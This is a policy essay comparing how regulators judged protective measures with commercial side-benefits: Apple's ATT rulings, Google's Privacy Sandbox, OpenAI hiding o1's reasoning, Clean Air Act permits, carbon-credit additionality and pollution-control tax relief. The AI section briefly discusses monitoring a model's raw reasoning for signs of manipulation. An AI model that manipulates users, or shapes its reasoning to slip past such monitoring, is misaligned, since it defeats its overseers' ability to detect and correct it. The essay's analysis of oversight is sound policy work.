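France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The authority's *Targeted advertising* states that it objected only to how Apple carried out App Tracking Transparency (ATT), not to its aim. Apple's window didn't collect consent that was valid under French law, so apps had to show their own second window. Users therefore had to accept tracking twice to allow it, but could block it with one refusal. France's data protection authority advised that marginal changes would have let Apple's window also collect valid consent, with the same protection for users.

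The full ruling, *Décision n° 25-D-02 du 31 mars 2025* (2025), contains much evidence of harm to others. In 2022, between 35% and 47% of users accepted tracking in Apple's window, while the companies that gave evidence reported 65% to 83% for their own windows. Criteo, an advertising company, placed 61% fewer advertisements on Apple devices in August 2021 than in February, but 5% more on Android phones, which had no such rule.

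This amounts to an informal difference-in-differences. If Criteo's business on Apple devices had followed Android, it would have been at 105% of its February level instead of 39%, so the estimated loss is about 63%. But Admax, another advertising firm, told the authority that some spending had moved from Apple devices to Android and raised prices there. Part of Android's growth was therefore an effect of ATT, so the comparison overstates the loss. The true effect is still unlikely to have been small, especially as several other firms reported large falls.

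Apple argued that people didn't realise how much companies tracked them, and that its rule covered every developer in the same position. It said the average acceptance rate was 50% to 60%, pointed out that the advertising industry had kept growing, and attributed any losses to users' own choices. The Autorité de la concurrence answered that the double window had biased those choices, and that the industry's ability to adapt did not show how it would have done without ATT.

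That second reply is correct, but it applies equally to claims that Apple profited. In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million over the same double request for consent. Its *Executive Summary* goes further than the French findings did on Apple's own finances. It states that App Store commissions rose and that Apple's advertising division earned more and handled more advertisements. It doesn't estimate what those revenues would have been without ATT, and Apple's services might have grown anyway.

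According to the Italian claim, as described in MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position?*, Apple gained in two ways. Weaker advertising income pushed apps towards paid models, on which Apple takes a commission, and rivals' weaker targeting made Apple's advertising more attractive. Reinhold Kesler's four-year study provides some independent evidence on the first. Using Google's app store as the control group, he found that ATT made an app 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about one app in 1,400, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Apple also earns commission on purchases inside apps, so the finding doesn't refute the Italian theory, but any large gain would have to come from those purchases or from advertising.

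In August 2026 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ended its case without a fine and made binding a set of commitments under which Apple will redesign its window. The authority's preliminary view was that Apple's wording and a warning hand symbol steered users towards refusing other companies' tracking, while the window for Apple's own advertising steered them towards accepting. However, only about 20% of users accepted in Apple's own window, according to an Apple estimate cited in the French ruling, though the others may have refused in spite of the steering.

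Under the commitments, Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and app makers will be able to merge the two consent requests. An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years. PPC Land reports that the case closed with no finding of infringement and that Apple rejected the authority's assessment. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), a statement from an advertising association that helped bring the complaint, instead presents the outcome as a finding that Apple broke the law. The Bundeskartellamt noted that Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue. It did not conclude that Apple had profited from ATT.

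None of the authorities needed a figure for Apple's gain. The French and Italian authorities established that Apple had imposed the rule on others, that the rule hurt them, and that a less burdensome version would have protected users equally well. The French authority set a flat fine because it thought that one based on App Store revenue would understate the effects in the neighbouring advertising markets.

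Apple told the Bundeskartellamt that ATT helps position it as a company that protects data well, and this benefit was never disputed. The reputation gain is safety-derived and common to all Apple's users. Any profit Apple made from the extra burden of the double window is closer to a separate gain, because Apple could have left that burden out.

Apple has appealed in France and said it would appeal in Italy. It also faces a £2 billion claim in London on behalf of app developers, and replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*).

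### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined a similar measure before it took effect. In 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies recognise a browser on different websites. Google planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for targeting and measuring advertisements while revealing less about each person. Google's rivals depended on the cookies, but Google would still have had plenty of data from its search engine, YouTube and users' accounts.

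In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google agreed not to design the tools to favour its own advertising business and to limit its use of some personal data, including Chrome browsing histories. It also agreed to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could intervene. A trustee monitored compliance.

The CMA also wanted evidence of the effects. From January 2024 Google turned off third-party cookies for about 1% of Chrome users, and advertising companies could compare three groups:

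- users with the cookies
- users without the cookies but with the new tools
- users with neither

Comparing the second group with the first shows the overall effect of the plan. Comparing it with the third shows how much the tools help.

Google reported that websites using its Ad Manager service lost 34% of their automated advertising revenue without cookies or the tools, and 20% with the tools but no cookies. The tools recovered about two-fifths of the loss. The economists Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi found a loss of about 29% on a different group of websites, and the tools recovered only about 4% of that loss. Criteo predicted that websites would lose 60% of their revenue and that Google's share of advertising on sites that use Ad Manager would rise from 23% to 83%. Criteo competes with Google and had reason to emphasise the danger, but its estimate of market share was more relevant to the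 CMA's concern than the revenue figures were.

Random assignment made these tests more reliable than the comparison of Apple devices with Android, but they still couldn't show what would happen to the market. With cookies missing for only 1% of users, advertisers could move their money to the other 99%. This exaggerates the loss, because advertisers couldn't do that within Chrome after a full removal. The tests also came before most companies had adapted to the tools. If rivals had become too weak to compete, Google would have gained from every user, including those in the control group.

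The CMA established a credible risk and got evidence about websites' revenue, but it never determined whether Google would have gained an advantage. In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and proposed to let users choose. In April 2025 it dropped the new choice prompt as well. The CMA released Google from the commitments that October because the plan that had raised its concerns no longer existed, and Google retired most of the tools. The CMA did avoid what happened in France, where the competition authority refused to suspend ATT in March 2021 and fined Apple four years later.

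### Hidden reasoning in AI models

Some AI models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A developer can show users the full text, a summary or nothing. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, it chose a summary. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it didn't want users to see the untrained text. It also listed competitive advantage among its reasons. The full text is particularly useful to rivals who want to train their own models on another model's reasoning, a technique called distillation.

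Critics objected that customers were paying for text they couldn't read. The software developer Simon Willison complained that hiding how a model handled a prompt made the model harder to build on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that showed its reasoning in full, and within weeks OpenAI was showing more detailed summaries. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that showing all the reasoning would lead to competitors training their own models on it, but acknowledged that some users wanted to see it.

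A user experiment would give a misleading estimate of what OpenAI gains by hiding its model's full reasoning. If OpenAI showed the reasoning to half its users, they might well use the model more, so hiding it would appear to reduce usage. The gain comes from slowing rivals' improvement, which helps OpenAI with both groups, so comparing them would miss it. The experiment could also eliminate the gain, since a rival needs only some accounts in the group that sees the reasoning to copy it. A staggered launch by country would fail too, because a rival can copy the reasoning wherever it appears.

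The gain is also hard to classify as either safety-derived or separate. It comes from keeping the reasoning secret, not from customers valuing a safer model, so it isn't plainly safety-derived. But if the protection really requires secrecy, the gain isn't separate either. The French authority's approach of looking for a less restrictive version that protects equally well is more useful. OpenAI can monitor the reasoning whether or not users see it, so monitoring alone doesn't justify hiding it. The case for hiding it is better where the raw text contains dangerous details that the answer leaves out. Even then, a company could filter those passages, or give the full text to vetted researchers who agree not to train models on it. Distillation is partly a safety problem too, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

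### Restricted release and limits on access

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics said the warning had generated publicity and withholding the model had kept independent researchers from checking the claims. In 2023 OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's design and training, citing both competition and safety.

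Holding a model back costs a company sales, so a simple revenue check will usually show a loss. But the company may gain a reputation for having powerful technology, a head start in using the model internally, and closer ties with the few customers who get access. An experiment can't measure the value of those ties if the company picks the customers itself. If the company says it limits the model to organisations that can handle it safely, contract records could help a regulator check whether it turned away equally careful applicants, and whether it required those it accepted to buy other services.

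Limits on who may use a model raise the same problem. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies whose majority owners are in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It said these companies could end up helping hostile armies and intelligence services, and could use distillation to compete with American firms. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic could both lose those sales and benefit from slower competitors, but only the loss would appear in its accounts.

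Access rules can shield a company from criticism as well as competition. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing, because companies could suspend the accounts of people who probed their models for faults. A company that blocks such testers may preserve its reputation with every customer at once. It can keep rivals out without blocking these testers. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

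## Judging what would have happened anyway: air permits and carbon credits

When nobody can run an experiment, officials have to estimate what would have happened otherwise from forecasts and company documents. Officials in two environmental programmes have long experience of this. American air regulators ask whether a change to a plant will raise its pollution. Officials in the United Nations' carbon market asked whether developers would have built a wind farm or a dam without the income from carbon credits. In both programmes, the forecast is written by the company that wants a particular answer.

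### How New Source Review compares past and future emissions

The US Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, which dates from 1977, requires large factories and power stations to get a permit before they make a major modification. Plants that already existed in 1977 could operate without one until they changed something. A permit usually requires the owner to install modern pollution controls, which can cost far more than the application.

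The Act defines a modification as a change to a plant, or to how it operates, that increases the amount of any pollutant it emits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has turned this into a calculation, which Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, a memo by the agency's head at the time, describes in detail. In simplified form:

projected increase = projected emissions − excluded emissions − baseline emissions

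The baseline is the plant's average annual emissions over 24 consecutive months, which the owner chooses from the ten years before the change, or the five years before it for a power station. The projection is the highest annual figure the owner expects in any of the five years after the change, or ten years for some changes that add capacity. The owner then excludes emissions that the old plant could have produced during the baseline period and that are unrelated to the change. Growth in demand is the usual example. If a town's electricity use is rising anyway, some of the extra coal its power station burns after installing a new turbine is unrelated to the turbine.

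Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year in its baseline period and expects to emit 1,090 after replacing a boiler. The owner attributes 60 of the extra tons to growing demand, which leaves an increase of 30. The threshold for sulphur dioxide is 40 tons a year, according to a permit document from Michigan EGLE, the state's environmental regulator, so the owner needs no permit. If only 50 tons were due to demand, the increase would be 40 and the owner would need one. That 10-ton difference is less than 1% of the factory's emissions. The choice of baseline can also change the result. If two busier years averaged 1,050 tons, the owner could use those as the baseline instead and would have to attribute only one ton to demand to avoid the permit.

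In 1998 the EPA doubted that anyone could separate demand from the effects of a change, because in a market economy a company could describe any increase in production as a response to demand. It changed its mind after industry gave examples in which the cause was clear, such as a product that becomes a fad or an accident at a competitor's factory. States and environmental groups challenged the exclusion for demand growth in court. In *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion because it covers only growth unrelated to the project. If a new boiler lets a factory meet demand more cheaply and it therefore produces more, the owner has to count the extra emissions even if the old boiler could have produced them.

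In the same ruling, the D.C. Circuit sent a record-keeping rule back to the EPA. The rule had let owners keep no records if they saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase in emissions. The court objected that an owner who underestimated the increase would then have no documents that could prove the mistake. The EPA set numerical thresholds for record-keeping in 2007, and the court upheld them in 2021, according to *New Source Review*, a policy timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

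### The exemption for pollution control projects

New Source Review once had an exemption for protective changes. The EPA created it for electric utilities in 1992 and extended it to other industries in 2002. The agency worried that the cost and delay of a permit discouraged companies from installing pollution controls. The EPA fact sheet *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2007) explains that, under the 2002 version, a company could go ahead with certain listed kinds of project after notifying its permitting authority.

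The project had to reduce one pollutant but could increase another, provided that the net effect was "environmentally beneficial". For example, a factory that burns off solvent fumes releases less solvent but more nitrogen oxides. A project that didn't significantly increase any pollutant didn't need the exemption, because it wasn't a major modification. The exemption therefore mattered only for projects that did, and judging those meant weighing one pollutant against another.

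The D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption in the 2005 ruling. The Act covers any change that increases any pollutant, and the EPA conceded that pollution controls are literally changes. It argued that Congress could not have meant to discourage them and that such a result would be absurd. The judges disagreed, writing that Congress could reasonably have decided that trade-offs between pollutants are hard to measure and that any significant increase should go through review. They also noted that Congress had written exemptions into the Act when it wanted them, such as one for clean coal technology. Congress added that exemption in 1990, however, so it is weak evidence of what Congress intended in 1977. The EPA removed the exemption for pollution controls from its rules in June 2007.

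The court ruled only that the EPA had no power to create the exemption. It didn't find that companies had abused it or that it had made the air dirtier. An AI regulator could face the same problem if its statute requires review of every change that raises a certain risk, so the legislature would have to write an exemption for protective changes into the law. The court's point about trade-offs applies even if the regulator has clear legal authority. An update that reduces self-harm but makes the chatbot worse at spotting fraud has no obvious net effect, and a company that judges the balance for itself will usually find it favourable.

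### Whether the agency may question a company's forecast

In 2010 the Michigan utility DTE spent $65 million overhauling one unit of the state's largest coal-fired power station. The day before work began, DTE sent the state a forecast that the unit's emissions would rise by 7,797 tons a year. It attributed the entire rise to growth in demand, so the projected increase attributed to the overhaul was zero.

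The EPA sued, and the case twice reached a federal appeals court. The lead opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. DTE Energy* (2017) called DTE's calculations "thoroughly superficial". DTE said it had relied on its business and engineering judgement but gave no supporting facts. When the EPA reran DTE's own computer model, the model predicted that demand would fall. Without the overhaul, the unit also couldn't have produced the extra emissions, because it already ran whenever it could and was out of service almost 20% of the time. The overhaul was meant to reduce those outages and would let the unit run at least 12 more days a year.

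Emissions fell after the overhaul. Judge Batchelder thought this should have decided the case in DTE's favor, because the EPA was trying to require a permit based on a prediction that had proved wrong. She voted against DTE only because the court's earlier decision in the case bound her. Judge Rogers dissented, warning that if the EPA could challenge forecasts in this way, companies would in practice need its approval before they started work.

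The fall in emissions is only limited evidence that the overhaul didn't raise them. Demand for electricity had fallen too, so the unit might have emitted even less without the overhaul. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the overhaul from the effect of lower demand. Before-and-after comparisons of a chatbot update have the same limitation.

The judges' disagreement left the EPA free to choose its own policy, and it has changed course with each administration:

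- In December 2017 Pruitt announced that the EPA would not "second guess" a company's forecast if the company had followed the required steps and made no clear error. The agency would sue only if actual emissions later rose significantly. It would also accept a company's intention to hold emissions down as relevant to the forecast.
- In December 2022 Regan (2022), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, withdrew that policy in a short memo that put nothing specific in its place.
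- In September 2025 Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, reinstated the 2017 policy, arguing that companies still needed clarity and that the 2022 memo had given no reasons.

The argument for this policy is that the rules deliberately let owners start work without prior approval, and that later measurements will expose a bad forecast. Owners remain liable if emissions rise, so the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program overstated its objection in 2018 that the policy frees companies from accountability for inaccurate estimates. But neighbours may have breathed the pollution for years before measurements reveal the increase, and under this policy the EPA would not have sued DTE.

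A more recent case shows how long a check on actual emissions can take. EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary near Detroit, makes fuel for steelmaking. In 2014 it asked Michigan to remove a limit on burning one of its waste gases, because the fuel it had been using with that gas was damaging its ovens. It forecast no significant increase in emissions, and Michigan approved the change that November. According to the *Opinion and Order Granting the Government's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), the neighbouring steelworks unexpectedly began taking less of the gas in 2016, which left EES Coke with more to burn. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the company's sulphur dioxide emissions in 2018 and 2019 exceeded both the baseline and the forecast by at least 40 tons.

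The EPA sent a notice of violation in 2020 and sued in 2022. In August 2025, almost 11 years after the state had approved the change, a federal judge held EES Coke liable. The court later ordered the companies to seek permits and pay a $100 million penalty. They have appealed, but in July the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Without Prejudice Defendants' Motion to Approve Amount* (2026), refused to suspend the permit order during the appeal. The companies estimated that the applications would cost up to $200,000 and said that the required controls would probably make the plant unprofitable. Such stakes give an owner a reason to forecast a small increase in emissions, though the steelworks' decision suggests that an honest forecast could also have been wrong.

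Owners can also lower the projected increase by counting emission cuts elsewhere in the same project. A 2020 rule lets them do so in the first step of the calculation, so a project that adds 60 tons at one boiler and removes 30 at another counts as an increase of 30. In 2024 the EPA proposed requiring these cuts to be legally enforceable, but it withdrew the proposal in July 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. A year later the D.C. Circuit rejected environmental groups' challenge to the 2020 rule, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*. A similar rule for AI would share the weakness of a net-gain test, and the invented chatbot company could also quietly relax the age check once the losses from the check had offset the earnings from the warmer tone.

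### How the carbon market tested projects

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let developers in poorer countries sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that their projects kept out of the air. Buyers in richer countries could use the credits to meet their emissions targets, which let them emit more themselves. If a developer would have built the project anyway, total emissions rose by the extra tonne the buyer emitted for each credit. Developers therefore had to show additionality, meaning that their projects would not have gone ahead without the credits.

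The United Nations' standard *Tool for the Demonstration and Assessment of Additionality* gave developers two main ways to show this. In the investment test, the developer showed that the project was not financially attractive without credits, usually because its expected rate of return fell below a benchmark for similar investments. In the barrier test, the developer argued that some obstacle, such as a lack of finance or trained workers, would have stopped the project but not every alternative to it. Either way, the developer then had to pass a common-practice test of whether others were already building similar projects without credits.

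The investment test's result is very sensitive to the assumptions, even though the test looks the most objective. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and will run for 20 years. The developer expects to sell $12 million of electricity a year and spend $2 million a year on upkeep, and the benchmark return is 8%.

| Assumption | Return without credits | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's forecast | 7.8% | 8% | Additional |
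| Sales 2% higher | 8.1% | 8% | Not additional |
| Construction 5% cheaper | 8.4% | 8% | Not additional |
| Lower benchmark | 7.8% | 7.5% | Not additional |

Nobody can predict 20 years of wind to within 2%, so an honest developer could report either result. Under the mechanism's rules, developers were supposed to test whether the result changed when they varied their main assumptions, typically by 10% in each direction. This wind farm would fail that test, but a developer who expected the test could lower the sales forecast by 8% at the start. The project would then stay below the benchmark even with sales 10% above the forecast. To catch this, an auditor would have to notice an 8% error in a forecast based on the developer's own wind measurements.

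The barrier test was even easier to pass, because almost every large project faces obstacles and most developers overcome them. A developer could truthfully describe a shortage of engineers without showing that it would have stopped the project or that income from credits would solve it.

The common-practice test relied on facts that outsiders could check, but it left out projects that were already in the mechanism. If a country had 50 wind farms and all of them had applied for credits, the test counted none of them, so a fifty-first would still appear uncommon.

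### How often the tests failed

Lambert Schneider (2007), in *Is the CDM Fulfilling Its Environmental and Sustainable Development Objectives?*, examined the documents of 93 registered projects. He judged additionality unlikely or questionable for about 40% of registered projects, which accounted for about 20% of the credits. The share of credits was lower partly because some very large projects destroyed industrial waste gases, and developers had little reason to pay for this unless someone bought the credits. Additionality is similarly easy to judge for an AI safeguard that costs money and attracts no customers.

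Cames and colleagues (2016) reached a much worse result in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission. After assessing the main project types and the rules for each, they estimated that 85% of the projects covered had a low likelihood of being additional and delivering the reductions they claimed, and only 2% had a high likelihood. Both studies depend on expert judgement about what developers would have done, so they share some of the weakness of the tests they criticise.

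*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) relies less on such judgements. It uses data on 1,350 wind farms in India, some with credits and some without, to identify farms that received credits even though developers had built less attractive ones without them. If a worse site was worth developing without credits, the better one probably was too. By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway.

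The comparison could be wrong for individual farms, because a farm that looks like a poor investment may have had a cheap loan or a customer who paid a high price. But the method also misses some farms that didn't need credits, because it can detect one only if someone built a worse farm without them. The 52% figure covers one technology in one country, so it doesn't apply to the whole mechanism.

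Supporters of the mechanism reply that its tests became stricter after early failures, and that stricter tests also reject good projects, which then never reduce any emissions. They add that developers earn credits for a limited period, at most 21 years for most projects, so a project that keeps running afterwards can prevent more emissions than it sold credits for. Credits may also have helped new industries grow until they no longer needed support. Rejecting good projects is a real drawback of any strict test. The argument about later reductions applies only to additional projects, because a wind farm that would have existed anyway prevents no extra emissions during or after the credit period.

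### Applying this to AI updates

A carbon developer and an AI company seeking the carve-out would both want their change to look unprofitable, and both know more than the regulator about their costs, customers and plans. New Source Review has a useful safeguard, which requires owners to take into account their highest internal projections of business activity, what they have told other authorities and their public statements. Under a similar rule, the chatbot company couldn't tell its board to expect a 10% rise in revenue and its regulator to expect none without explaining the difference.

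The demand exclusion would be harder to copy. It requires that the old plant could have produced the extra emissions, which places some limit on a power station because it can run for only so many hours. An old chatbot can usually serve more users if the company rents more computers, so nearly any growth would meet that condition. The regulator would have to rely entirely on whether the growth was related to the update, and a company in a booming market could attribute almost all of it to demand, as DTE did.

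For software, though, an experiment can often settle this. DTE couldn't run the same generating unit both with and without its overhaul, and a developer can't build the same wind farm both with and without carbon credits. But a chatbot company can give the warmer tone to only some of its users and compare them with the rest. Growth in demand affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Regulators should therefore give forecasts little weight where an experiment is possible and safe. They still need forecasts for gains that an experiment would miss and for protections too important to withhold from some users.

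In those cases the regulator also needs to recheck the forecast. New Source Review requires many owners to record emissions for five or ten years after a change. The carbon market measured how much electricity a wind farm produced each year, but it didn't normally reopen the decision on additionality. Five years would be too long for AI, because a company may ship hundreds of updates in that time and nobody could attribute the revenue to one of them. Checks after three months and after a year would be more practical. Withdrawing an update is also much easier than undoing a $65 million overhaul, so a regulator could let a protection go out immediately and later require the company to submit any profitable extra for ordinary review.

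Some updates that should fail would still pass, and their share would depend on who applies. Suppose companies submit 100 updates, of which 40 contain a hidden growth feature. The test catches three-quarters of those 40 and wrongly rejects a tenth of the other 60. It passes 64 updates, and 10 of them, or about 16%, should have failed. If the fast route then attracts another 100 updates with hidden features, the same test passes 89, of which 35, or about 39%, should have failed. The test is just as accurate in both cases, so a regulator that measured its accuracy in a small pilot would underestimate how many bad updates get through once companies learn that the route is worth using.

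A regulator could check for this problem by adapting the method used on Indian wind farms. It would compare the updates that received relief with similar ones that companies sent through ordinary review and openly sold as improvements. If one company advertises a warmer tone to increase subscriptions and another gets relief for the same feature by calling it protective, the second approval deserves another look.

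## Tolerances, deductions and partial relief

Air regulators and carbon auditors had to answer yes or no, but tax officials can grant part of a tax break. American tax rules for pollution equipment therefore allow a small commercial gain without reducing the relief, and subtract a larger gain from it.

### The 5% rule

Section 169 of the US tax code lets a company deduct the cost of pollution control equipment from its taxable income over 60 months, instead of over the equipment's life, which may be 20 years. The total deduction is much the same either way, so the company benefits by getting it sooner. Congress created this relief in 1969 and made it permanent in 1976.

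The EPA's *Guidelines for Certification*, which date from 1982, explain the conditions. The equipment must not "significantly" increase the plant's output or capacity, extend its useful life, reduce its operating costs or alter the nature of its production process. An increase, extension or reduction is significant if it exceeds 5%. (A change in the nature of a process has no obvious percentage.)

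The result depends heavily on what the 5% is a percentage of. Section 169 uses the operating unit most directly associated with the equipment, which is usually much smaller than the company. For example, the EPA expects a fluidised bed, a cleaner way to burn coal, to fail the test almost every time, because the associated unit is the boiler itself. An AI regulator would also have to choose a unit. A feature that earns $200,000 a month adds 2% to the revenue of the invented chatbot, but it would add 20% to the revenue of a teen plan that brings in $1 million a month.

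A fixed limit also gives a company close to it a reason to buy a slightly less efficient model, because equipment that cuts operating costs by 4.9% can get full relief while equipment that cuts them by 5.1% gets none. The guidelines set no standard for how certain anyone must be that the true figure is under 5%, a problem that statistical margins address in experiments. If the company and the EPA's regional office disagree about the figure, the office, which judges only the pollution control, certifies the equipment anyway and warns the Treasury, which decides the financial question.

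The rule on cleaner processes draws a distinction like the one between retraining an AI system and adding a filter to it. A foundry that replaces a dirty furnace with a clean electric one gets no relief for the furnace, because its purpose is to melt iron. A copper smelter that installs a cleaner furnace and a plant that turns the furnace's waste gas into acid gets relief only for the acid plant. The rule saves officials from dividing the cost of a furnace between making metal and protecting the air, but it favours add-on devices even where a cleaner process would do more good.

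The EPA is more generous and lets equipment other than buildings qualify even if it does something besides control pollution. It reasons that a stricter rule might push companies away from sensible equipment and towards less efficient devices with a single function. The applicant states and justifies the percentage of the cost that belongs to pollution control, and the regional office reviews the figure. Allowing a second function is close to the opposite of the FDA's "solely" test for security patches.

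### Subtracting the profits

Section 169 also denies relief to the extent that a company will recover the equipment's cost from profits, whether by selling the waste it captures "or otherwise". The EPA doesn't count general revenue, from which a solvent company eventually recovers all its costs, because "otherwise no profitable firm would ever be eligible". It counts money from identifiable sales, such as sales of captured chemicals or a fee for treating another company's waste. If customers get the use of the equipment at no extra charge as part of a package, the EPA counts no profit unless the rest of the package is merely ancillary.

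The *Amortizable basis* regulation from the IRS, the US tax agency, gives the example of a company that builds a treatment facility for $400,000. Because 80% of the facility's capacity serves plants old enough to qualify, the relevant cost is $320,000. The company expects to make $80,000, a quarter of that cost, by selling recovered waste over 20 years, so it loses a quarter of the relief.

| Step | Amount eligible for faster deduction |
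|---|---|
| Cost of the qualifying share | $320,000 |
| Portion built after 1968 (90%) | $288,000 |
| After subtracting $7,200 of depreciation already taken | $280,800 |
| After the 25% reduction for profits | $210,600 |
| After multiplying by 15/20, because the facility's life exceeds 15 years | $157,950 |

Only the fourth row concerns profit. In general, the share of relief that survives it is:

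share kept = 1 − (estimated profits / cost)

Estimated profits are sales of recovered waste minus running and selling costs. They exclude any money the company saves by reusing the waste itself, although a large enough saving could still break the 5% rule on operating costs. The calculation doesn't discount future income. If the $80,000 arrives as $4,000 a year for 20 years, it is worth about $34,000 today at 10% interest. A rule that used this figure would cut the relief by 11% instead of 25%.

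The company makes the estimate once, and nobody revises it if the price of waste later changes. This gives the company certainty but leaves the government with whatever forecast the company could defend at the start.

Tax officials count only identifiable sales, which avoids most of the work of estimating a counterfactual. They don't ask whether customers bought more steel because the mill was cleaner. This makes sense for a by-product that is weighed and invoiced, but it would hardly work for a chatbot. The $40,000 a month that the hypothetical distress classifier brings in from parents and schools would not count as profit, because it comes through ordinary subscriptions with no separate charge. The $200,000 from the warmer tone would not count either. The rule would apply to a company that licensed its classifier to other chatbot makers, but to few other cases.

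### The Texas formula

Texas has a more ambitious version. In 1993 its voters approved an exemption from property tax for equipment that companies install to meet or exceed environmental rules, so that obeying those rules wouldn't raise a company's tax bill. TCEQ's *Property Tax Exemptions for Pollution Control Property* (2017), draft guidance from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, explains how to calculate relief for equipment that is only partly for pollution control:

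relief share = (capacity factor × new cost − comparable cost − present value of saleable product) / new cost

- The new cost is what the company pays for the equipment.
- The comparable cost is the price of similar equipment without the pollution control.
- The capacity factor is the old equipment's capacity divided by the new equipment's, so that a company gets no relief for expanding.
- The present value of saleable product is what the company will earn, after production costs, from anything the equipment recovers. The formula discounts each future year at 10%, so a dollar next year counts as about 91 cents.

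If the answer is zero or negative, the company gets nothing.

In the agency's example, a factory expands and replaces its dust collector. The new collector costs $20 million, and the comparable cost is $5 million. Capacity rises from 100 tons a year to 150, so the capacity factor is 0.67. The factory sells the dust for $100,000 a year and spends $50,000 a year to produce it, leaving $50,000 a year, which has a present value of about $307,000 over ten years.

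relief share = (0.67 × $20 million − $5 million − $0.307 million) / $20 million = 40%

If the factory threw the dust away instead of selling it, its relief would rise only from 40% to 42%. The expansion reduces the eligible amount by $6.6 million, and the comparable cost reduces it by another $5 million. The formula mostly measures how much of the equipment the company would have bought for ordinary business reasons.

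The comparable cost is sometimes easy to find. For a double-hulled barge, which is less likely to leak into the water, it is the price of a single-hulled one. If no comparable product is on the market, under the rules the applicant turns first to an earlier application, then to the original price of the old equipment in today's money, and finally to an estimate of what the alternative would cost to make.

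Many companies never use the formula. TCEQ's *Tax Relief for Property Used for Environmental Protection*, which contains the rules as amended after a 2025 consultation, has a long table of equipment with preset percentages, mostly 100%. An application based on the table costs $150, and one based on the formula costs $2,500. Some entries have their own no-benefit condition. For example, replacing a refrigerant with a cleaner one qualifies in full only if the cooling unit doesn't gain capacity or efficiency.

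### The dispute over steam generators

The formula was difficult to apply to heat recovery steam generators. A simple gas-fired power station burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust escape. A heat recovery steam generator uses some of that heat to make steam that drives a second turbine, so the station produces more electricity from the same fuel and less pollution per unit of electricity. The extra electricity and the environmental benefit come from the same process, so the station cannot have one without the other.

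In 2007 the Texas legislature put these generators on a list of pollution control property. At first the agency let owners propose their own methods of calculating the relief. Many of the results were 100%, and county tax appraisers appealed. In 2009 the legislature required uniform standards, which the agency took to mean that everyone had to use the formula.

Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, had applied that April for full relief on one plant. In 2012 it submitted calculations for two plants, based on the formula. The agency's executive director first replied that the generators were used only for production. After the commissioners sent the case back, he ran the formula with his own inputs.

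| Plant | Brazos Electric's result | Executive director's result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | 60.73% | −82.55% |
| Jack County | 74.66% | −277.5% |

Most of the disagreement was about the comparable cost. Brazos Electric used $150,000, the price of the pipes that would have carried the exhaust to the chimney without the generator. The executive director used the price of a new boiler that could make the same amount of steam. Both choices are reasonable because the formula doesn't define "comparable," which could mean what the company would otherwise have installed or what would do the same job.

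The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Brazos Electric in May 2019. Justice Lehrmann, in *Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*, reasoned that the legislature had already classed the generators as at least partly pollution control equipment, so the agency had to grant more than 0%. Because the generators also produce electricity, it had to grant less than 100%. She declined to say whether the formula was faulty or the agency had merely applied it badly.

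That left almost the whole range open, so the agency asked an advisory committee for a number. TCEQ (2019) recorded that industry recommended 75%. TCEQ's *Tax Relief for Pollution Control Property Advisory Committee Minutes* (2019), for a meeting that December, show how far apart the other methods were:

- One approach averaged a 71% reduction in emissions with a 50% gain in output, which gave 61%.
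- Another compared the cost of a whole plant with a steam generator and one without. It gave anything from 14% to 47%, depending on the source of the prices and on whether one counted electricity sales.
- Nobody could find a price for a boiler of the right size, because power companies no longer built them. One member worked out that 48 small boilers would produce the same output, which gave about 60%, but he didn't think the comparison was fair.

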